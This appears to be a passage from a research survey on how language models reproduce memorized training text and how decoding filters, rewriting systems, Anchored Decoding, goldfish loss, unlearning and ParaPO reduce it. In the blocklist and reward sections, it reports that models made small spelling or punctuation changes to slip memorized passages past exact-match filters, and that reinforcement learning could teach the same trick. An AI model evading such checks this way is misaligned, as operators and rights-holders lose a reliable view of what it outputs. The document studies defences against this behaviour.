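Merrill and colleagues measured how temperature affects copying in text that Pythia-12B generated without a prompt. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the share of 10-grams that were absent from the training data from 93% to 71%, and at 0 it was 69%. Pythia was better at predicting a token when it completed a sequence from the training data, so a lower temperature tends to favor those tokens. Raising the temperature to 1.1 brought the average match length below that of human text, but the longest match was still 375 tokens.

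Beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once, can lead to more copying. With eight candidates and no prompt, Pythia reproduced a 408-token passage of training text. Without a prompt or any randomness, the model writes the same document every time, so this is a single example and doesn't show how often such copying happens. With four candidates, the longest match was 18 tokens, and with eight candidates and a prompt from the training data, the results were less extreme.

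Aerni and colleagues, in contrast, found that temperature had a negligible effect on how much chat models copied. But they compared only temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and most of Pythia's loss of novelty came between 1 and 0.5, so the two results may not conflict.

Chat models may also be less sensitive to temperature because their training leaves them fewer plausible next tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that decoding settings changed aligned models' task performance by less than 10% and base models' by up to 31%. These results don't measure copying, so they support this explanation only indirectly. Running one chat model at several temperatures between 0 and 1.2 would help settle the question. Until someone does, it makes sense to avoid beam search and low temperatures when a base model writes stories, and to expect little benefit from doing so with a chatbot.

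### Blocklists and recitation filters

A blocklist prevents a model from completing any phrase on a list. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, describe one called MemFree:

1. Before the model goes into use, a program stores every n-gram of the listed text in a Bloom filter, a compact index.
2. At each step, the model proposes a next token.
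3. The program looks up the n-gram that ends with this token.
4. If the n-gram is on the list, the program sets the token's probability to zero, and the model chooses again from the rest.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program converts it into positions in the row with several formulas and sets the bits there to 1. The program looks up an n-gram by checking whether the bits at its positions are all 1. The filter never misses an n-gram on the list, but occasionally other entries have already set all the bits for an n-gram that isn't on it, and the model then avoids a harmless phrase.

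A filter of all the 10-grams in the 800-gigabyte Pile takes 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues kept only the 10-grams that occur more than once, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. The smaller filter takes 1.6 gigabytes.

For example, suppose the list contains only the sentence "The gray cat slept on the warm stove", and n is four words. A model that has memorized the sentence has written "The gray cat", and its first choice for the next word is "slept". That would complete a listed four-word phrase, so the model uses its second choice, "dozed". It can then write "on the warm", because every four-word run ending in one of those words contains "dozed". "Stove" would complete the listed phrase "on the warm stove", so the model writes "oven" instead.

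The result, "The gray cat dozed on the warm oven", contains no listed phrase, but anyone who knows the original would recognize it. With 10-grams, changing one token in every ten gets past the filter. Ippolito and colleagues found that models often did this without being told to, changing the spacing, the punctuation or an occasional word and then continuing the memorized passage. The phrase "false sense of privacy" in their title refers to this problem.

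Some providers instead check a passage after the model has written it. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, which is close to the usual 50-token minimum. Ippolito and colleagues found that slightly altered copies got through this filter too. The "recitation" errors that Aerni and colleagues received from Google's interface suggest that Google used a similar filter.

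A filter that detects copied text can only withhold it, and when a model assigns a memorized passage a probability close to 1, asking again will usually produce the same passage. But a user who wanted a new poem may be better off with no answer than with an old poem that has a few words changed.

### Rewriting after detection

Another option is to find the copied parts and have a model reword them. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called BloomScrub. The system looks up every 25-character run in an answer in a Bloom filter and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If the longest quotation reaches a set limit, the system gives a second model the answer and a list of the quotations to reword. It then checks the new version and repeats the process up to a set number of times. If a long quotation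 remains, it can refuse to answer.

When its refusal option is on, BloomScrub blocks every quotation from the listed texts at or above the length limit, because a Bloom filter detects every entry stored in it. BloomScrub doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it also works with commercial chatbots.

The researchers tested BloomScrub on a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on news articles, using the first 200 tokens of each article as the prompt. Without protection, about 20% of outputs contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. With BloomScrub, at most 0.1% did, even without refusals. On the *New York Times* articles, the longest match with the real continuation fell from 542 characters to 54 with BloomScrub and to 73 with MemFree. With BloomScrub, the model's answers to questions about the articles were about as accurate as before.

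Some long matches should be allowed. One such match was "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", a 62-character name that has no good paraphrase. A system set to refuse answers with matches over 50 characters would refuse any answer containing this name.

Rewording a memorized story is a poor remedy when a user has asked for a new one, because the story is still not new and a search for matching text will no longer find it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this kind of copying remains an open problem.

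### Steering away from listed works

Two other methods use examples of protected text to change the model's choices more broadly. The older one, reverse context-aware decoding (R-CAD), finds a protected passage related to the request. It then runs the model with and without this passage in the prompt, and lowers the probability of tokens that the passage makes more likely. This takes twice as long as ordinary generation. In the BloomScrub tests, its output sometimes had missing spaces or made-up words.

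Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, instead change the model's internal state. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts this state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, or feature, should ideally respond to a single concept. SCOPE gives every feature $i$ a score:

$$Q(i) = \Pr(\text{feature } i \text{ is more active on a protected text than on a general text})$$

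A score of 0.5 means the feature doesn't distinguish the two kinds of text. SCOPE selects the features with the highest scores. While the model writes, SCOPE sets any of these features to zero if its activation exceeds a threshold, then converts the list back into an ordinary internal state.

The researchers tested SCOPE on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Their win rate is the chance that a method reduces similarity to the source more than a randomly chosen rival does. With Gemma on books, SCOPE's win rate was 70.9%, compared with 63.3% for R-CAD and 49.0% for MemFree. Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 67.3% to 66.7%.

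A win rate ranks the methods but doesn't show how much copied text remains, and SCOPE offers no guarantee. It is also unclear what the selected features respond to, since a novel's wording doesn't reveal whether its copyright has expired. A feature that is more active on protected novels than on general text might respond to fiction, in which case suppressing it could make new stories worse. Comparing protected novels with unpublished ones would test this.

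### Near access-freeness

All of these methods except the sampling settings need a list or samples of the text to avoid. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a standard that doesn't depend on matching an output to a source. For each protected work $C$, they imagine a safe model that has never had access to it. A model is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt, its output probabilities stay within $k$ bits of the safe model's. In the strictest version, this means that for any kind of output $E$ and any prompt $x$,

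$$p(E \mid x) \leq 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(E \mid x)$$

If the safe model would write a certain page with probability $2^{-300}$ and $k$ is 100, the real model would write it with probability at most $2^{-200}$. If $k$ is 300, the limit is 1, so it places no restriction on how likely the real model is to write the page.

One way to make copying less likely is to split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, train a model on each half, and combine the two models. Each model may memorize its own half, but the combined model is unlikely to produce a passage that only one of them memorized. The split is hard to arrange for text with thousands of copies on the web, because some copies will probably end up in each half.

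*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the standard and still enable verbatim copying. The protection applies only to a single prompt that is independent of the training data, not to a series of prompts or a prompt built from a work's ideas, such as a detailed plot summary. If the prompt contains the protected text, even the safe model will repeat it, so the standard allows the real model to do so too.

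### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard without splitting any data. It combines an ordinary large model, $p_r$, which may have memorized protected text, with a small safe model, $p_s$, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, it stays as close as possible to the large model without moving too far from the safe one.

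It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. At token $t$, the method uses

$$p_t^* = \arg\min_{p} D(p \,\|\, p_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(p \,\|\, p_s) \leq k_t$$

where $k_t$ is the allowance for that token. If the large model is already within the allowance, the method uses its probabilities unchanged. If the allowance is zero, it uses the safe model's. Otherwise it uses a weighted geometric mean of the two, with just enough weight on the safe model to meet the limit.

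#### The budget

The user sets an average allowance $k$ per token. Unspent allowance carries over, so the method can stay close to the safe model in some places and depart from it in others. Numbering the tokens from 1,

$$k_t = \max\left(0,\; t\,k - \sum_{i<t} a_i - \delta\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the divergence already used on token $i$, and $\delta$ is the prefix debt, a deduction for a suspicious prompt. To calculate $\delta$, the method finds the five prompt tokens that the large model predicted much better than the safe one, and averages the logarithms of the ratios between the two models' probabilities. The opening of a famous novel produces a large debt, so the safe model writes the first few words.

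Suppose $k$ is 1 and the debt is 2.5. The large model starts reciting a memorized passage at token 5. It gives each correct token a probability of 99%, while the safe model gives each one 0.1%.

| Token | Allowance | Large model's divergence from the safe model | Spent | Probabilities used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | Safe model |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Safe model |
| 3 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Large model |
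| 4 | 4 − 0.2 − 2.5 = 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Large model |
| 5 | 5 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 2.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 | Mixture |
| 6 | 6 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.0 | Mixture |

If the two models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions, the chance of generating the memorized token falls from 99% to about 39% at token 5 and 22% at token 6. At 22% per token, a 50-token copy is practically impossible.

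#### The guarantee

For an answer of at most $T_{\max}$ tokens, the total budget is $K = k\,T_{\max}$. He and colleagues prove that

$$D(p^* \,\|\, p_s) \leq \max(0,\, K - \delta) \leq K$$

The proof works because the divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, and the allowance rule keeps that sum within the budget. This limits an average, so it doesn't directly cap the chance of any particular passage. Vyas and colleagues show that an average limit gives such a cap only if the log ratio of the two models' probabilities is rarely far from its mean. A stricter version, also derived by He and colleagues, limits every token's probability to $e^{k_t}$ times the safe model's. This version produced more fluent text for the same reduction in copying, but less accurate facts.

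The guarantee weakens as the budget grows. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a memorized passage a 5% chance. Reciting the passage then uses about 3 units of budget per token, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. If $k$ is 1, there is no debt, and the first 100 tokens of an answer used none of the budget, the unused budget lets the large model recite the next 50 tokens word for word. If $k$ is 0.1, the large model can recite only about three.

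Real answers use some of the budget along the way, so this is close to the worst case, but it still matters for ordinary requests. He and colleagues found that copying usually began near the start of the output, and they designed the prefix debt to address this. However, they tested this with excerpts from novels as prompts. In a tutorial, a memorized configuration file might appear only after several paragraphs of new text.

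#### Models that use different tokens

The two models must normally have the same vocabulary of tokens, and few safe models share one with a popular large model. He and colleagues trained a safe model, TinyComma 1.8B, to use the same vocabulary as Llama 3.1. For pairs with different vocabularies, they use bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. An English token is about four bytes long.

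For each of the 256 possible next bytes, the byte-level version adds up each model's probabilities for all the tokens that fit the text so far and begin with that byte. The method then applies the same budget byte by byte, so it can diverge from a memorized passage in the middle of a word.

#### Results on six pairs

The researchers paired two safe models with three large ones and tested them on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They averaged six measures of copying and calculated how much of the gap between the large model and the safe model each method closed. The table gives the best results among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. The first number is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and the second is another model's rating of fluency out of 5.

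| Large model | Safe model | Safe model alone | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.20 / 3.21 | 0.44 / 3.77 | 0.53 / 4.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comma 7B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.23 / 3.75 | 0.49 / 3.90 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.18 / 3.26 | 0.37 / 3.80 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Comma 7B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.25 / 3.95 | 0.42 / 3.98 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
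| Llama 4 Scout | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.27 / 3.97 | 0.47 / 3.75 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Comma 7B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.37 / 4.30 | Did not reach 75% | 0.56 / 4.46 |

CP-Fuse also mixes two models, but it aims to stay equally close to both and has no adjustable budget. It was designed for two equally good models trained on separate data, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. TokenSwap replaces only the probabilities of common words, such as "the" and "of", with the small model's. MemFree reached the 75% level with only one of the six pairs, and a system prompt against copying reached it with none.

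Anchored Decoding slowed Llama 3.1 70B by a factor of about 1.1, compared with 1.3 for CP-Fuse and TokenSwap. It also needs memory for a second model and access to both models' probabilities, so a customer of a closed chatbot can't add it.

These are strong results for stopping a base model from continuing a novel. He and colleagues didn't use instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear how well the method works for everyday chatbot requests.

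#### What it lets through

Using a safe model does little to prevent copying of text that it has also memorized, such as software licenses, openly licensed code and poems old enough to be out of copyright. Someone who asked for a new sonnet could still get one of Shakespeare's. Openly licensed web pages may also contain quotations from protected books, so the safe model may have memorized some of those too.

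Borrowed plots are hard to prevent because a plot contains much less information than the text that tells it. An information limit high enough to allow fluent prose may easily also allow someone else's plot.

The method can also suppress text a user wants. A large model's predictions may differ sharply from the safe model's because the large model has memorized a novel or because it has learned an obscure fact, and the divergence looks the same in both cases. A more capable safe model reduces this problem.

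### Choosing a method

If the texts to avoid are known, as when a publisher wants to keep its own catalog out of a chatbot's answers, the best choice is to check each answer against an index of those texts and refuse if a long match remains. For factual writing, BloomScrub's rewriting step fixes many answers that a plain filter would reject. For a story or poem, it is better to discard the answer and ask for another, perhaps with a changed prompt. MemFree is faster than rewriting, but it leaves near-copies that are harder to detect than exact copies.

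An operator who does not know the texts but has access to the model's probabilities can use Anchored Decoding with a small budget. This suits fiction better than tutorials, which depend on exact facts and commands. The operator should still search the output for long matches, because the safe model may itself reproduce old or openly licensed text. A customer of a closed chatbot can only do that search.

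## Training models to copy less

The methods in the previous section leave a model's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without those methods can still get the memorized text. Developers can also keep a model from memorizing long passages during pretraining. Further training afterward can make the model less likely to recite passages it has memorized, but the passages mostly stay in the weights.

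### Removing duplicates

Models rarely memorize a passage they have seen only once or twice, so a first step is to delete extra copies from the training data. Von Arx and Dieudonné note that earlier studies found this deduplication reduces verbatim copying.

Removing duplicates from training data is hard because it requires deciding what counts as a copy. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, give the example of a syndicated news article that appears on many sites, each with its own header, advertisements and footer. A program that deletes only identical pages would keep every version, and the model would still be trained on the shared paragraphs many times. Huang and colleagues studied Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, yet most of the passages that the largest model could reproduce were still common in the data.

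Stricter deletion rules reduce copying more, but they remove too much text. In the retraining experiments described earlier, recall nearly disappeared only when researchers deleted all text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a passage. Nobody could apply that rule to a whole corpus, because nearly every document shares some five-token phrase with another.

Deduplication also affects text that people want a model to memorize. A model trained on the Gettysburg Address only once probably couldn't recite it on request.

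### The goldfish loss

Hans and colleagues leave the duplicates in and change the loss. The model reads each passage in full, but training ignores its predictions for some of the tokens:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $G_i$ is 1 if token $i$ counts toward the loss and 0 if training drops it, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count. On average, training drops one token in $k$. When the model later starts to recite the passage and reaches a dropped token, it has to predict that token from general patterns in the language. A wrong prediction usually makes the output diverge from the original.

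Suppose the model gives each token it trained on a probability of 0.999, and $k$ is 3. The chance of an exact copy then depends on the length of the passage and on how easy the dropped tokens are to guess:

| Length of passage | Ordinary loss | Goldfish loss, 95% chance of guessing each dropped token | Goldfish loss, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 98.4% | 75.3% | 2.5% |
| 50 tokens | 95.1% | 41.1% | 0.0009% |
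| 256 tokens | 77.4% | 1.1% | Practically zero |

The method should therefore protect a novel much better than a software license, whose missing words are easy to guess. There is a good chance that the model can still produce short strings, such as the name of an Nginx setting, if they are predictable.

Training must drop the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model will eventually learn all of them. Hans and colleagues choose the tokens with a hash, a formula that turns the preceding $h$ tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. Training drops the next token if the number is below $1/k$, so a repeated paragraph has the same gaps on every website. If $h$ is too small, the model can fail to learn common phrases. With $h = 7$, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with "Power". They chose $h = 13$ because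 common phrases are rarely that long.

#### Results and costs

In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at $k = 4$. They also trained models with about a billion weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that each appeared 50 times. With the goldfish loss at $k = 3$ or $4$, the models' recall of these passages was close to that of a model not trained on them. In about 80% of cases with $k = 4$, the first wrong token was one that the goldfish loss had skipped during training.

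The method also seems to work in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion weights on 500-token continuations of old books. After 128 exposures, the largest ordinary model's continuations of most passages scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with the originals, while the goldfish models' scores stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) dropped half the tokens while training models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, and exact recall fell to about the same level as for unseen text. Recall rose slightly in the larger model as training continued, probably because it had already memorized some of the dropped tokens during its original pretraining.

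The main drawback is extra training. With $k = 4$, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. When trained on the extra text, it predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model, and its benchmark scores were not consistently lower.

The goldfish loss doesn't guarantee that a model won't memorize a passage. Two near-copies can have different gaps if their wording differs just before a dropped token, and the model may learn the whole passage from the two together. Beam search with 30 candidates also recovered more text, especially at larger values of $k$. These recall tests all used the opening of a training document as the prompt, so they don't show how much the method reduces copying in response to everyday requests.

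### Does next-token prediction itself cause copying?

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tested whether models produce less original work because they learn by predicting one token at a time. They used four toy tasks, since a program can compare every output in such a task with the complete training set:

- **Sibling Discovery.** Five "parents" have 500 "children" each. The model sees examples that list two children and then their shared parent, such as "g, f, Y", and has to produce new ones.
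- **Triangle Discovery.** The model learns which of 999 points have links between them, and has to name three points that all link to one another.
- **Circle Construction.** The model has to write a scrambled list of links that joins nine points into a circle. A list with different points but the same scrambling counts as a copy, much like a story in which only the names have changed.
- **Line Construction.** This is the same task with a line instead of a circle.

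Sibling Discovery is a simplified version of wordplay. The writer of "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

The score is the share of outputs that are valid, new and different from one another. If $T$ is the set of outputs,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of distinct outputs in } T \text{ that are valid and not in the training set}}{|T|}$$

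In one worked example, a model produces eight triples. Three are invalid, two are in the training set and one repeats another output, so the score is 2/8.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token prediction trains the model to solve this task the wrong way. The model predicts the parent only after seeing both children, so it can name the parent they share without ever learning to choose a parent first. To predict the second child, it must instead learn which children share a parent, and there are about 1.25 million such pairs. A model that chose the parent first would need to learn only the 2,500 links between parents and children.

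They compared this with two methods that predict many tokens together. One is teacherless training, which they mixed with ordinary training. It makes the model predict the whole example without seeing any of its earlier tokens. The other is a diffusion model, which starts with a fully masked text and fills it in over many steps.

Google's Gemma 2B scored nearly five times as high on the two discovery tasks with teacherless training as with next-token prediction alone, and it copied much less. In almost every setting, next-token models scored low mainly because they copied. A small diffusion model also scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. But teacherless training helped small models little or not at all, and on the circle and line tasks, the small multi-token models copied slightly more than the next-token models did.

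This is good evidence that the training objective can affect copying when examples are limited. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data, and they warn that success on such simple tasks doesn't guarantee success on harder ones. They also tried teacherless training on news summaries. On one dataset, the larger models' summaries differed slightly more from one another, but this test didn't measure copying.

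Another option is to train models to fill gaps in a text, which has a mixed effect on memorization. Von Arx and Dieudonné found that a model trained this way had memorized about a third fewer 32-token passages than an ordinary one, counting passages it had at least a 0.1% chance of completing exactly. But it had memorized more of the passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

#### Random seeds

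Nagarajan and colleagues also put a string of random letters, called a seed, before each training example. They then gave the model new seeds and asked for new examples. Its outputs varied even with greedy decoding, and it often scored higher than with ordinary random sampling. The researchers don't fully understand why meaningless letters help.

Seeds made the outputs more varied but did not reduce copying. They also require special training, although *String Seed of Thought* (2025) includes a version that just puts a random string in the prompt.

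Multi-token training seems to reduce copying without limiting what a model can store. In a control experiment that tested this, the multi-token model reproduced the matching example perfectly when given a seed from its training. It had memorized the training data but did not reproduce it from a new seed.

### Instruction tuning and unlearning

Most developers start with a model that has already memorized a great deal. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, compared several ways to make such a model copy less, using four measures:

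- **Web copying.** The model gets 64 tokens of a web page and writes the next 32. The score is the percentage of cases with an overlap above 0.5, based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- **Book copying.** This is the same test with 200 tokens of a book and a 50-token continuation.
- **Creative overlap.** The model writes stories, poems and speeches. The score is the percentage of 11-grams that also occur in the Pile.
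- **Quotation recall.** The model has to recite the opening of a named public-domain book or poem. Here a higher score is better.

The creative test is closest to ordinary use, but its 11-token matches include stock phrases, and Chen and colleagues do not report a figure for human writing.

Ordinary instruction tuning already reduced copying a lot in a test of Tulu 3, a public training recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to Llama 3.1 8B. The full recipe reduced copying of web text from 33.4% to 19.9%, copying of books from about 16% to 1.2%, and overlap in creative writing from 17.3% to 8.7%. Quotation recall rose slightly, from 26.5% to 28.0%.

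Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered creative overlap only to 15.0%, so most of that improvement came from the later training stages. This is further evidence that specification gaming did not cause the copying in this model, though another training recipe might have a different effect.

Unlearning is more targeted. A developer trains a finished model to forget particular texts. Chen and colleagues tried two methods. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the loss on those texts, and negative preference optimization treats them as rejected answers without supplying preferred ones. Both nearly eliminated copying from the books the model was supposed to forget, but had almost no effect on creative writing.

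Huang and colleagues ran harder tests of unlearning and found that it often failed to remove the memorized text and made the model worse. They think models reconstruct memorized passages partly from general features of language, which would make it very hard to remove a passage without damaging other abilities. Unlearning may still be a suitable response to a publisher's complaint about a specific book, but it is a poor remedy for copying in new stories, because nobody knows in advance which texts the model will reproduce.

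### ParaPO

ParaPO, short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization, trains a model to prefer a paraphrase to the memorized original. Chen and colleagues built the training data as follows:

1. They took a million web documents from the Pile and gave the model the first 64 tokens of each.
2. They compared the model's next 32 tokens with the real ones and kept the 16,000 documents with the closest matches.
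3. They had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reword each 96-token passage.
4. They trained the original model on the pairs, with the paraphrase as the chosen text and the memorized passage as the rejected one.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts without a separate reward model. For each pair, the loss is

$$\ell(x, y) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

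Here $x$ is the memorized passage and $y$ is its paraphrase. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a fixed copy of the model made before this training assigns to it. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which was 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in probability.

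At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the paraphrase ten times as likely and the original a thousand times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.34. Over 96 tokens, a thousandfold drop requires each token to become only about 7% less likely.

#### Results on a base model

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, in percent:

| Method | Web copying | Book copying | Creative overlap | Quotation recall |
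|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Unlearning by negative preference optimization | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

ParaPO reduced copying from books by about 90% even though it trained the model on web pages, so the model had learned something more general than avoiding the 16,000 passages used in training. Training on paraphrases alone had little effect. The model also had to learn to reject the original passages, and this worked much better when it had memorized them.

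The training also left the model hardly able to quote anything, and its scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning fell by about three to five points. Qwen2.5 7B's creative overlap fell from 15.1% to 10.2%, with smaller losses in other abilities. Its quotation recall fell from 31.0% to 12.5%, but its mathematics score rose.

#### A switch for copying

To keep quotation available, Chen and colleagues trained a version with a copying setting in the system prompt. The paraphrase was still the preferred text when the prompt contained "Copying: No", but they reversed each pair for "Copying: Yes" so that the model learned to prefer the original. In another version, they used general preference pairs from Tulu 3 for half of the training data to preserve the model's other skills.

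The next table shows the effect on the fully trained Tulu 3 model. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. AlpacaEval 2 uses a second model to judge the quality of the first model's answers. Higher scores are better on both.

| Version | Web copying | Creative overlap | Quotation recall | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
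| Tulu 3 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| System prompt only | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 18.3 | 7.1 | 24.5 | 79.3 | 33.9 |
| ParaPO | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| Switch, copying off | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| Switch, copying on | 14.4 | 8.6 | 21.0 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| Switch and mixed data, copying off | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |
| Switch and mixed data, copying on | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 34.8 |

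The system prompt, which Aerni and colleagues had also used, asked for wholly original text. It barely changed overlap in creative writing but cut quotation recall by more than a third, so it mostly suppressed copying that users had asked for.

With mixed data, Chen and colleagues' switch let the model quote almost as well as before when copying was on, and cut web copying by more than half when it was off. But turning copying off also lowered the instruction-following score by about six points and the answer-quality score by about nine. Without the mixed data, the answer-quality score fell to 5.2.

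A developer who only wants a story-writing model would do better with plain ParaPO, which had less creative overlap than the mixed version and much better answers. ParaPO with random passages is also worth considering. It reduced creative overlap half as much as plain ParaPO, but it kept most of the quotations and slightly improved both scores for general ability.

#### What stays in the weights

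The switch shows that ParaPO changes when the model recites memorized text but doesn't erase the text. The same weights produced 27.5% of the quotations with one system prompt and 10.5% with the other, so the text must still have been there when the model didn't recite it. Later training could presumably change this behavior again, since fine-tuning on novels has brought back recall in other models. Anyone who relies on ParaPO should therefore repeat the copying tests after each later round of training.

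The method also works mainly on longer passages. In Tulu 3's stories, the share of 11-grams found in the Pile fell from 7.5% to 3.8%, but the share of 5-grams fell only from 97.4% to 97.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model still begins memorized passages but has learned to stop reciting them partway through.

The training had almost no effect on borrowed plots. In a separate test on story prompts, the share of stories with more than four events from a known book fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, but the share with more than two of its characters rose from 5.9% to 6.4%. Chen and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion weights, and larger models memorize more.

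### Rewarding variety instead of newness

Much recent work on creative writing tries to make a model's answers less like one another, which is a different problem from copying. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". This repetition doesn't show that any poem came from the training data.

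How much a model copies is related to how similar its answers are to one another. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training setting that increases memorization. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was 0.37 at the setting's lowest value and 0.53 at its highest. But copying can also decrease while answers become more similar, so a developer can't use a measure of one as a substitute for the other. Tulu 3's training reduced copying, while several studies that *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reviews found that this kind of training makes answers less varied.

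Many of the new rewards measure only variety. DARLING, a method from 2025, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and sorts them by meaning. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by

$$D_i = \frac{G - n_i}{G - 1}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $n_i$ is the number with the same meaning as answer $i$, including itself. If four answers recited four different published poems, each would get the highest possible diversity score, 1.

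*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) also rewards distance from the model's usual answers. It trains one model to write short guidance for each prompt, which a second model then uses to answer. Only the first model learns from the reward, so training doesn't reinforce any particular answer. Out of 64 answers per prompt, an average of 22.8 were good, different from one another and unlike the usual ones. Training the answering model directly produced an average of 16.4 such answers with one method and 7.6 with the other.

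They deliberately don't test whether an answer is new to the world, which they consider nearly impossible to check outside a few fields. They also argue that, as models learn more of what people have written, what is new to the model differs less and less from what is new to humanity. That would be a good argument if their reference set contained everything the model had learned, but it contains only a sample of the model's answers. A memorized poem that the model rarely recites would be far from that sample and could earn a high reward.

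*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains models to switch into a style closer to that of a base model at chosen points in a story. Human judges found the resulting stories more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of comparisons. The main measures of variety again compare the stories only with one another, so they don't detect copying from training data. This matters because base Llama had twice as much overlap in its creative writing as Tulu 3 in Chen and colleagues' tests. The risk may be smaller here, because the training examples use the base model mostly where the next word is uncertain, and recited text is usually very predictable.

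*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds separate scores for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality to the DPO loss. A novelty score can discourage recitation only if it compares the answer with existing text.

A developer could combine the two aims by searching the training data during reinforcement learning. An answer would get its usual reward for quality and variety only if it had no match of 50 tokens or more, not counting text from the prompt or quotations the user asked for. The search would also have to detect near matches, or the model might learn to change a word every few lines, as models did when Ippolito and colleagues blocked exact matches. An answer that retold a familiar plot in new words would still get the full reward.
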